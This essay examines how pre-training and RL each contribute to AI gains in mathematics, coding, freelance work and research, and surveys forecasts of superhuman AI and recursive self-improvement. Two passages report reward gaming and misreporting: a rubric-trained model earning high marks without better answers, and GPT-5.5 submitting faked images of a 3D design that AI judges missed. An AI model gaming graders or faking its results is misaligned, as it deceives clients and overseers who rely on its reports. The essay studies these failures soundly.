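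The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, but no number of failures could prove that it would never succeed, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Still, if its average chance of success had been as high as 1 in 4,000 per attempt, it would have had only about a 4% chance of failing every time. Its actual chance was probably lower than that, and RL raised it to near certainty, so for practical purposes RL added a new ability.

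On a harder type of factory problem, even partial credit never led to a complete solution. Practice on easier problems could replace the partial credit, but only if they resembled the target problems. An equally difficult practice set that required a different kind of reasoning didn't help.

Sun and colleagues also used RL to train a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. The model could then combine features it had practised separately, such as moving walls and gravity, in 60% to 70% of cases, up from almost none. But it still scored close to zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly.

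### Problems at the edge of competence

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue of Carnegie Mellon University studied when RL adds ability and when it only makes a model more reliable. They pre-trained models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then ran RL on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

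On problems within the range of pre-training, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The researchers also ran RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved within 128 attempts. Pass@128 then rose both on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the practice problems were too easy or much too hard. RL therefore added ability only if pre-training had left room for improvement and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do.

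This explains much of the disagreement, since standard benchmarks resemble a lot of the text in pre-training, while the string functions and factory puzzles don't. It doesn't explain all of it. In the 450-step run, the base model failed 31% of the test problems even with 256 attempts, so it had room to improve, but RL didn't raise its pass@256. That run used a fixed set of practice problems instead of problems chosen to be at the edge of the model's ability.

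Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that a model fails on its first attempt but sometimes solves when given many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard RL cannot learn from the unsolved problems that would extend a model's abilities. As the model improves, it becomes able to solve some of them. Microsoft AI used a similar rule for choosing problems. With this kind of selection, what the original base model can solve in many attempts need not be a permanent limit.

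A second Carnegie Mellon experiment addresses compounding more directly. The researchers varied the share of pre-training made up of simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, then gave every model the same RL. When these problems made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, RL didn't teach the model to solve harder problems in that setting. At 1%, the model could learn to solve problems with as many as 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

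The same RL had almost no effect after one kind of pre-training and a large effect after another. Changing the scoring scale would not remove this difference, so it is stronger evidence of an interaction than the different slopes in the chess experiments. But the researchers changed the content of pre-training, not the amount of compute, and their models were very small. The interaction can also reverse, since RL added nothing at pass@128 when pre-training had already covered a type of problem thoroughly. Pre-training seems to help RL most when it teaches the parts of a solution but not the whole solution.

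### What RL does to individual chess moves

Shen and colleagues studied how RL changed the moves chosen by the chess models from which they had derived the joint scaling law. For each position, they sampled 128 chains of reasoning to estimate how likely the model was to play each legal move. They then compared these probabilities before and after RL.

If RL only sharpened the model's existing probabilities, the new probabilities would equal the old ones raised to some power and rescaled to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, for example, moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the ranking stays the same. This formula fitted only moderately well, and the best power varied a lot from one position to another.

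On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On harder ones, it more often raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already ranked first, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Because these effects partly cancelled out, RL hardly changed pass@16 for the larger models and sometimes lowered it slightly. Extra pre-training was often a better use of compute than more RL for improving pass@16.

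The original model may still be able to find a move to which it gives a probability below 5%. If the probability is 4%, the model will play the move at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. But many puzzles require several correct moves in a row, and a line of three such moves would come up only once in about 15,600 attempts. RL could therefore make a practically unreachable solution common by raising the probability of moves that were each only fairly rare. It did less to make the models look further ahead. They learned to consider more alternatives but still struggled with lines longer than five moves.

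### Do the 2026 proofs bear on the question?

The proofs of famous open problems were new to mathematicians, so the models can't have copied them whole from their training data. Models can therefore do more than repeat solutions they have read. But the base model might already have been able to write such a proof once in a billion attempts, and RL might only have made it more likely.

Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the companies haven't disclosed how they trained the models, and none has published a base model's attempts at the same problems. OpenAI's finished model found proofs with a modest amount of inference compute in its average result, but that doesn't show which stage of training made this possible.

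The length of the proofs is a weak reason to credit the later stages. A long proof needs many correct steps in a row, so small improvements in each step multiply, as in the 20-step example. A base model seems very unlikely to complete such a proof in any realistic number of attempts, even if it could do most of the steps separately. But fine-tuning on worked solutions could also have made the steps more reliable, so this is not evidence for RL in particular.

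### An experiment at frontier scale

A large laboratory could settle most of the dispute with two base models that differ only in pre-training compute. It would train two copies of each, one with a short RL run and the other with a much longer one. The RL runs should use no solutions written by other models, and should keep choosing new practice problems at the edge of each model's ability. The test problems should date from after the training data ends and require a formal proof or a program that passes hidden tests, so that models cannot succeed by recalling or guessing answers.

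Before starting RL, the laboratory would give each base model perhaps 10,000 attempts at every test problem. With 500 problems and 20,000 tokens per attempt, this would take 100 billion tokens per model. That is about a ninth of the maximum number of tokens that a thousand steps of Microsoft AI's RL could have used, so the amount of computation would be manageable. If a model failed all 10,000 attempts at a problem, its chance of solving it on any one attempt would almost certainly be below 1 in 3,000. Comparisons after RL should hold the total number of tokens equal, not just the number of attempts, because RL tends to make answers longer.

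Qu proposes two further measurements before RL. One is whether the model can carry out each step of a known solution separately. The other is how often it completes the solution when given the first few steps. A model that can do each step but can't solve the whole problem unaided probably needs practice in combining them. If it can't do the individual steps, it probably needs more pre-training or fine-tuning first.

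The most informative test problems would be those that neither base model solved in 10,000 attempts. If RL only brings out existing ability, even the long runs should solve very few of them, and pass@1 on the other problems should level off near the base models' pass@10,000. If RL builds new skills, the long runs should solve many more of the previously unsolved problems than the short ones. If the stages compound, the model with more pre-training should also solve more of these problems after the same amount of RL. Both models would start from an observed score of zero on these problems, which largely avoids the argument over scoring scales.

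## Do the gains reach fields where answers are hard to check?

Most professional work has no formal proof or hidden tests to check it against, and no program can reliably tell whether a legal brief, a building design or a choice of research topic is good. If better pre-training produced most of the gains in mathematics and coding, every field with plenty of text should have improved too. If RL with automatic checks produced them, fields without such checks should be well behind. If the two stages compound, those fields should be even further behind, because they also miss the extra gain that RL gets from a better base model.

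### Why mathematics and coding suited RL

Automatic checking makes large RL runs affordable. Microsoft AI used up to 7,040 attempts in each training step, and its runs lasted thousands of steps. If an expert took ten minutes to grade each attempt, one step would require about 1,170 hours of work. A program can grade the same attempts at almost no cost. In Physics World, Arora, a researcher developing an AI proof assistant, says RL suits mathematics because its answers are so clearly true or false. Arora expects such assistants to replace the people who label solutions as correct.

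Without a reliable check, RL becomes risky as well as expensive. It strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so if a grader regularly misses some kind of mistake, the model learns to make that mistake.

RL also needs many problems of the right difficulty. Decades of competitions have produced mathematics problems with known answers, and public software projects contain huge numbers of bug fixes with tests. In a field with few graded problems, a model must repeat the same ones and may memorise them, as probably happened in Yue and colleagues' own run.

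Pre-training benefits from how much mathematicians and programmers publish, especially because a proof or a program contains the steps as well as the result. People in many other professions leave few written records of how they reached their decisions. RL can do little to improve a model on a subject that pre-training covered too thinly, as in the Carnegie Mellon experiments with artificial word problems.

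Models can also practise mathematics and coding quickly, because nothing has to happen in the physical world. If each attempt at a task took a week, as a biology experiment might, a thousand training steps would take about 19 years. A laboratory could run all the attempts within a step in parallel, but each step has to start from the model that the previous one produced.

Even tasks on a computer can be hard for AI to practise, Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI and the future of math*, a conversation with Grant Sanderson of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown. Buying something online is easy to check, because the order either went through or it didn't. But shopping sites block automated visitors, so a developer can't run a thousand copies of the same checkout, and building a working replica of every site takes a lot of labour.

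A developer can save a coding project and start hundreds of identical copies from that point. If one attempt succeeds and another fails, the cause must be something the model did differently. A model can't start a business or trade for a day twice under the same conditions, so it is much harder to tell which decisions led to success. Patel calls tasks that a model can repeat from the same starting point "grindable", and thinks being able to repeat a task matters as much as being able to check the result. He has no inside knowledge of the laboratories and describes his theory as naive, but it explains why some easily checked tasks improved slowly. Repetition would matter less if developers found a way for models to learn from far fewer attempts.

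### Proof is only part of mathematics

The same difficulties exist within mathematics. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, from August 2026, Ord points out that computers took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century and most routine algebra over the past 40 years, and are now taking over proof. Ord argues that this would still leave the most important work, which is choosing which questions to ask and founding new areas of mathematics.

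A mathematician can't find good questions by going through all the possible ones, because more mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit distance problem this way before the stars burned out. People somehow find important questions without considering most of the unimportant ones. Ord sees very little evidence on whether AI can do this, partly because there is no good benchmark for it. Without one, developers also have no good reward for training the skill with RL, so models would have to pick it up indirectly, from reading mathematics in pre-training or from learning to prove things in RL.

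Ord also tries to quantify how much of the work lies in the question. If it takes 100 bits to write down a theorem, the question of whether it is true contains 99 of them and the answer supplies one. But this measures how many alternatives the question rules out, which may have little to do with how hard the question was to find. By the same measure, mathematicians were missing only one bit of the Riemann hypothesis from 1859, but it took 167 years to get it.

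New areas of mathematics are even harder to reward because their value can take a long time to become clear. Sanderson gives the example of group theory, the study of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that symmetry mattered for solving equations, but this did not give him the solution he wanted. About fifty years later, Évariste Galois developed the idea much further, and the French academy rejected his papers. By Sanderson's account, the idea took about a hundred years to settle into a form that mathematicians agreed was good. Using the academy's opinion as an RL reward would have discouraged one of the most productive ideas in mathematics.

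A developer could in principle reward a model for asking questions that later turned out to be fruitful. But training data that includes modern mathematics already reveals which ideas succeeded. The developer would have to pre-train a separate model only on old texts, and there may not be enough of them.

Sanderson imagines a program that keeps extending Lean's library of formal mathematics for years without human supervision. Lean would guarantee that every step was correct, but not that the results were interesting. Sanderson would therefore want another model to guide the search, and the value of the output would depend on how well that model judged what was interesting.

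*The fall of the theorem economy*, by Bessis, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems alone. By this standard, a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no explanatory paper would be only part of the job. In a talk described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao also treats problem solving as one part of mathematics, and the part that AI has affected most.

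The results of autumn 2026 do not refute Ord, because people had posed all the famous problems long before, but they do blur the boundary he draws. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a model can invent something that helps prove a given statement. RL can reward such inventions because the proof either works or fails, but it has no comparable way to reward an idea that has not yet solved anything. Ord accepts that AI may soon learn to produce such ideas too.

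### A sceptical forecast from before the breakthroughs

Scepticism about AI's ability to prove theorems now looks mistaken. In an Epoch AI interview online by March 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that the hardest problems AI could solve were at about contest level. Litt thought the few open problems it had solved were no harder than an easy or middling Olympiad problem. Litt also said that models had not solved problems that required creativity, and doubted that they raised mathematicians' productivity by more than one or two per cent.

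OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and the Millennium Prize problems began to be solved within the year. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, is in number theory, one of the areas where Litt had found models weak.

Breakthroughs in mathematics came before models could complete software projects that take a person six months. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, and METR's time horizons for software had reached only about 27 hours by November. Litt had thought the biggest obstacle was that models could not do any six-month task, and that high-quality mathematical research would be no surprise once they could complete software projects of that length. Mathematics may have moved ahead because a model can try many approaches to a problem and discard the ones that fail. A proof that takes people years to find may also not require years of connected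 work.

Some of Litt's observations remain useful because they suggest that, even within mathematics, models were strongest where checks and practice problems were most plentiful. Models were better at optimisation and at proving inequalities, where they could test ideas by writing code and where, he guessed, training data was easier to generate. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched for a published result and added a step or two. The later proofs show that such weaknesses can disappear quickly, at least for questions with a definite answer.

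### Pre-training and transfer between subjects

The main reason to expect the gains to spread is that pre-training needs no grader. A model learns to predict a legal judgment the same way it learns to predict a proof, and Ivanov's comparison suggests that base models which predict code well usually predict other text well too. If pre-training drove much of the progress in 2026, models should also have improved that year at work outside mathematics and coding.

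RL on mathematics could also teach habits useful elsewhere, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* by comparing more than 20 downloadable reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere.

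The researchers then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. The copies trained with RL generalised well to other subjects, while those fine-tuned on written solutions often lost general abilities. The fine-tuned copies also changed much more internally, which may explain the loss. The poor transfer in the wider comparison may therefore have come from how developers trained those models rather than from a basic limit on what models can learn from mathematics.

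Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that transfer between areas also depends on pre-training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six areas. Mathematics, coding and science, which are common in pre-training data, improved even when RL used problems from other areas. Logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables, which are rarer in that data, improved substantially only when RL used problems from the same area.

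The compounding explanation predicts this kind of interaction, but the researchers compared subject areas and did not vary pre-training itself. The areas also differ in other ways, such as how similar their problems are to one another. Because every area had automatic checks, the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to work that only people can judge.

### Replacing the automatic check

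Developers can also extend RL by rewriting open questions so that software can check the answers, as Microsoft AI did with its proof problems. In *Nemotron-CrossThink*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained models on multiple-choice and short-answer questions from many subjects, including the humanities. Scores rose by 12.8 points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by 11.3 points on GPQA Diamond. But with such questions the model gets no credit for a well-constructed argument, which may be the most valuable part of the work.

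Another approach is to have a language model grade the answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. In the simplest version, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for recommending urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 1 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 6 of the 9 points, or a score of 0.67. The grading model still makes judgments, but each one is narrower than rating the whole answer.

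*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared RL using rubrics with RL using a single overall rating from the grading model. Rubrics led to scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to 7% higher on GPQA Diamond. Both methods rely on a model's grading, so the results don't show how rubrics compare with a reliable automatic check. HealthBench also uses a language model and rubrics to score answers, so some of the larger gain may come from learning to satisfy that kind of grader. The smaller gain on GPQA Diamond is better evidence of improved reasoning, because its questions have definite answers.

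Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, applied the method to writing and other open-ended tasks. They wrote or generated more than 10,000 rubrics and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 examples. Its average score on open-ended tests rose by 5.2 points, which put it 2.4 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 20 times its size. During training, the model learned to earn high marks without writing better answers, so the researchers added rubrics to penalise this.

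Model grading has worked best on mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek trained one model, the verifier, to find flaws in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier can give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so DeepSeek trained a second model to check that the flaws were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the second model, from 0.85 to 0.96. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a model to write proofs. With a large amount of inference compute, that model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition.

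Proof is an unusually favourable case for RL because a flaw is either there or not, while writing has no such standard. Sanderson thinks models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but not a good one from something people would choose to read. RL with such a model as the grader would improve poor writing, but would then stop helping or make the writing worse.

Graders of practical work can fail badly too. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety tried to replace human judges of freelance work with AI judges, which it calibrated on older models and then used on newer ones. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about two and a half. In one 3D modelling task, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its design, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D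 model and inspecting its geometry. If a developer had used a grader that missed the fakes to reward GPT-5.5 in RL, the training would have taught it to fake more images.

### Freelance work

Those judgments were part of the Remote Labor Index, the best public measure of whether AI can do varied work for a client. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each and were worth more than $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

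| Period | Best system | Share of projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Most of the apparent acceleration in scores after July comes from the percentage scale. Scores rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month up to July and 6.3 afterwards, but in log-odds the monthly gains were about 0.25 and 0.32. The overall rise is large on either scale, and it happened on work that has no simple automatic check. This is the strongest evidence that the gains extend beyond mathematics and coding.

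The index can't show which training stage caused the rise. It coincided with the fall in pre-training loss in 2026, as we would expect if pre-training were the cause. But developers may also have used RL on similar projects, and models can produce many designs, animations and websites by writing code, so better coding would have improved these directly.

Some of the gain also came from how the July evaluation was run. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety thinks this arrangement turned extra spending into better work. Even an unreliable grader can help, since it only has to find some faults that the first agent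 can correct.

US export controls interrupted the July test after 218 of the projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed every remaining project, it would have scored 14.6%, still the highest. Anthropic itself reported the November figure, for Fable 5.2 at high effort. In the company's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21%, so Fable 5.2's score is not typical of leading models.

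The index only requires acceptable work, so a score of 100% would mean that AI could satisfy ordinary clients, which is far short of being superhuman. Each project also starts with a complete brief, while much professional work consists of finding out what the client needs. Success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer, which suggests that the obstacles differ from those in coding. A model could fail a short project that required a skill it lacked, such as judging how a piece of jewellery would look.

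### Judgment in research

In METR's November results, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that depend more on judgment and are hard to score, as well as on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

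That is clear progress in a year, but from a low starting point. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, so a model can evidently reach the bar without producing something researchers would use. A few coarse ratings are too little to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to measure. The philosophy result also matters for training, because a model that judges arguments worse than people do is a poor source of reward for RL on arguments.

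Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports how OpenAI's agents performed on tasks from the company's own researchers. Without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. RL is supposed to be well suited to coding, so ease of checking can't fully explain which tasks are difficult for models. Real software may be harder because it is larger and less self-contained than the problems models train on.

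Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Naam compares two estimates of how long a task can be before AI's success rate falls below 80%. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

The comparison depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If 15% of real tasks are impossible because of missing information or access, a model has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam discusses this objection. A 50% threshold is less sensitive to impossible tasks, and it shows a much smaller gap. Since the agents completed 46% of the tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% time horizon was probably around two hours, about a thirteenth of METR's highest figure for tasks with checkable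 answers.

The best models passed a two-hour time horizon on METR's tasks in August 2025, so performance on OpenAI's everyday research tasks seems to be a little over a year behind. The lag may be growing, because Naam finds that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend suggests, though four months is a short period to measure a trend.

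AI is probably further behind at choosing what to research than at carrying it out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that can complete well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. But Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that models can already solve, because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better.

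## Forecasting when early competence becomes superhuman

In 2024, models solved hardly any high-school competition problems. By late 2026, they had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In many other fields, models are now at much the same stage as they were in mathematics in 2024. They sometimes complete a whole task well, but few people would choose them over a good professional. If those fields follow the same path, by about 2028 models will be superhuman in them, meaning better than the best human experts on a stated set of tasks.

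This inference has three premises:

- The inputs keep growing. Compute, data and methods would have to improve as much in the next two years as they did in the last two.
- The field responds to those inputs as mathematics did.
- Early competence marks the same point on the curve. The gap between today's models and the best experts would have to be about as wide as it was in mathematics in 2024.

A simple formula combines them:

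time to superhuman = distance to the best experts ÷ (growth in inputs × response to inputs)

Mathematics took about two years. Suppose that in another field the best experts are 1.5 times as far ahead, inputs grow two-thirds as fast, and the field gains half as much from them. None of these differences is extreme, but together they turn two years into nine. Two years could also be too long an estimate. If inputs grew 1.5 times as fast as in mathematics and everything else were the same, the field would take 16 months.

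The assumption that pre-training and RL will both keep growing is partly safe. Raschka expects the big laboratories to keep investing in pre-training. Further growth in RL compute is less certain because it no longer starts from a tiny share of the budget.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks AI has only a short way to go in other fields. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that Wang argued after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the hardest problems in almost every other field take less sheer intelligence. Wang thinks models still lack practical knowledge of each field, working pipelines and experiments.

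That assumes a model able to solve the hardest problems can also solve easier ones. OpenAI's agents are a counterexample. In October they failed more than half of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours, and probably few of those were as hard as the Navier–Stokes problem. Gaining practical knowledge and running experiments may also take the longest.

The inference also has a selection problem, since people draw it from mathematics because progress there was so fast. Progress in driving was much slower. A Stanford University car finished a 132-mile desert course without a driver in 2005, but Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

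### Are other fields improving as fast?

We can test the premise about response by comparing how quickly scores rose in log-odds, which makes gains from different starting points more comparable.

| Test | Period | Change in score | Log-odds gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME, from GPT-4o to o3-mini | May 2024 to January 2025 | 9.3% to 87.3% | 0.5 |
| Remote Labor Index, best system | October 2025 to November 2026 | 2.5% to 41.3% | 0.25 |
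| OpenAI's research tasks of two to four hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 0.15 |

On this measure, AI improved about half as fast at freelance work as at competition mathematics, and about a third as fast at OpenAI's research tasks. If progress on the research tasks continued at the same pace, agents would complete 80% of them by about August 2027. They could then reliably do work that takes OpenAI's staff an afternoon, which would be useful but not superhuman.

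The comparison probably makes the slower fields look worse than they are, because a given improvement in the model moves a test's score less when the tasks vary widely in difficulty. The Remote Labor Index covers many kinds of work, while the AIME tests only one subject. Still, the comparison is some evidence that two years is too short for most professional work, unless progress speeds up.

### Patel's argument from AI research

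Patel expects progress to speed up greatly. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

This argument assumes only that training improves AI at AI research as it did at mathematics. Automated researchers would then improve AI at everything else, including law and architecture.

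Patel begins with signs that AI already speeds up AI research. He cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. He also cites OpenAI's figure that the top 10% of users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026, and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The two company figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, not how much faster research goes as a result.

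Patel then treats mathematics as a preview. He accepts Ord's point that AI has progressed most where results are easy to check, such as finding counterexamples, and has shown little ability to ask powerful questions. But he draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

The missing ability matters a lot in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand things, and they care about many conjectures only because working on them might lead to new theories, so working through a long list of conjectures has limited value. An AI laboratory can use a recipe that trains a better model without understanding why it works, and Patel notes that deep learning has needed little new theory for a decade and a half. Trying a long list of possible training methods could therefore be very valuable to a laboratory.

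Patel also thinks AI research contains many overlooked ideas that models are well suited to find, because finding them takes persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields. His example is the Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. By then, many researchers already knew that attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw on any earlier part of a text, could help models train in parallel and handle longer passages. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

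We can pick out the pieces that mattered with hindsight, but researchers in 2015 also had many others, and we don't know how many combinations they would have had to try. Testing a combination also takes much more compute than trying an approach to a proof, because a laboratory has to train a model rather than just generate some tokens. It can test on small models first, but some methods only show their value in large ones.

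### The objections Patel answers

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies to a reader of the essay who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress it describes. Patel largely agrees about the present, saying that models are still worse than people at almost everything. But he points out that GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task, even though it still can't do his video editor's job. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separates those two models. The resulting AI would have the same general capability as people, and would soon surpass them.

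GPT-3 came out in 2020, so this means about six years of progress in one. Suppose that in each of those years training compute grew fourfold and methods improved sixfold, in line with Epoch AI's estimates. Effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year, or about 190-million-fold in six years. Automated researchers can't build data centres much faster, at least at first. If compute still grew only fourfold in the decisive year, methods would have to improve about 48-million-fold to match that.

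That may not be impossible. People learn most skills from far less data than models do, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. But it is vastly more than the 36-fold improvement that two years of sixfold yearly progress would bring, and AI's success in mathematics is little evidence that improvements of that size are easy to achieve.

Another reader, Cindy Wu, doubts that AI research is as easy to check as Patel assumes. Someone first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game, and Wu thinks this is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as pre-training loss on held-out text, which is easy to calculate. Others would apply to any kind of AI, such as how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether it could work out general relativity from texts written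 before 1700.

Loss alone is a weaker guide than this suggests because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on RL. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI, though their losses were almost the same. An automated researcher that looked only at loss would have seen no value in one of the most important advances of the period.

Loss can be misleading in other ways. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, though it could be extremely capable. Patel's other measures would catch such a case, but they are slower to run and each covers only some of what people want from AI.

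Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, using public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This supports Patel's view of pre-training, but RL in medicine or law is a harder case because someone still has to decide what counts as a good answer.

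Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to train AI on large numbers of processors. He thinks this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models dramatically different in nature. If Lambert is right, AI research will speed up and be limited by a shortage of good ideas. Coming up with good ideas is also the part of mathematics where AI has shown least ability.

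### Pachocki's next range of loss

Pachocki expects something similar, but for a different reason. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, according to 虎嗅网. When the loss of its base models fell to about 0.76, solutions suddenly began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat. Pachocki thinks "we could conceivably see" a similar rush of basic advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, according to overfeed.news's summary of the post. He also expects further transformative abilities when loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70.

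OpenAI already had a model with a loss of 0.732 in November. If loss keeps falling by the 0.156 a year that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured for 2026, a model would reach the top of the range, 0.70, in about two and a half months and the bottom, 0.68, in four, both in early 2027. At the average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, this would take 10 and 16 months, which puts the range between autumn 2027 and spring 2028. If part of the 2026 drop came from catching up on delayed work, the slower dates are more likely.

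We can infer little about any particular field from these dates. Nobody knows which abilities will appear in that range, and 虎嗅网 notes that today's tests may not cover them. An avalanche in AI research would also require performance in research to improve with lower loss as it did in mathematics. There is some early evidence that AI contributes to such research. Researchers working on pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that key insights came from discussions with its coding agent, Codex, and one said an idea worked only after a change that Codex suggested.

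Steady progress can explain the avalanche in mathematics without a sudden jump in ability. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 open problems and the model has a 0.1% chance of solving each. It will solve about one. If steady progress then adds 4 to its log-odds of success, the chance rises to about 5% and it will solve about 52. To people reading the results, this would look like a long lull followed by a sudden jump. The same could happen in other fields where a laboratory can try many tasks and keep the successes. The effect would be less dramatic in a field like surgery, where a 5% success rate is useless.

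### Kokotajlo's faster forecast and Erdil's slower one

In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind disagree about whether automated research would set off an explosion of progress.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research becomes fully automated | slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
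| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | The same explosion before 2029 | about 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 |

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an estimate between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's. He wrote in Import AI (2026) in May that there was at least a 60% chance that AI could carry out AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

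They disagree mainly about what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supply of compute and human data stays roughly fixed, but better AI uses them more efficiently to build still better AI. This loop has to continue through many tenfold improvements before stopping. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years.

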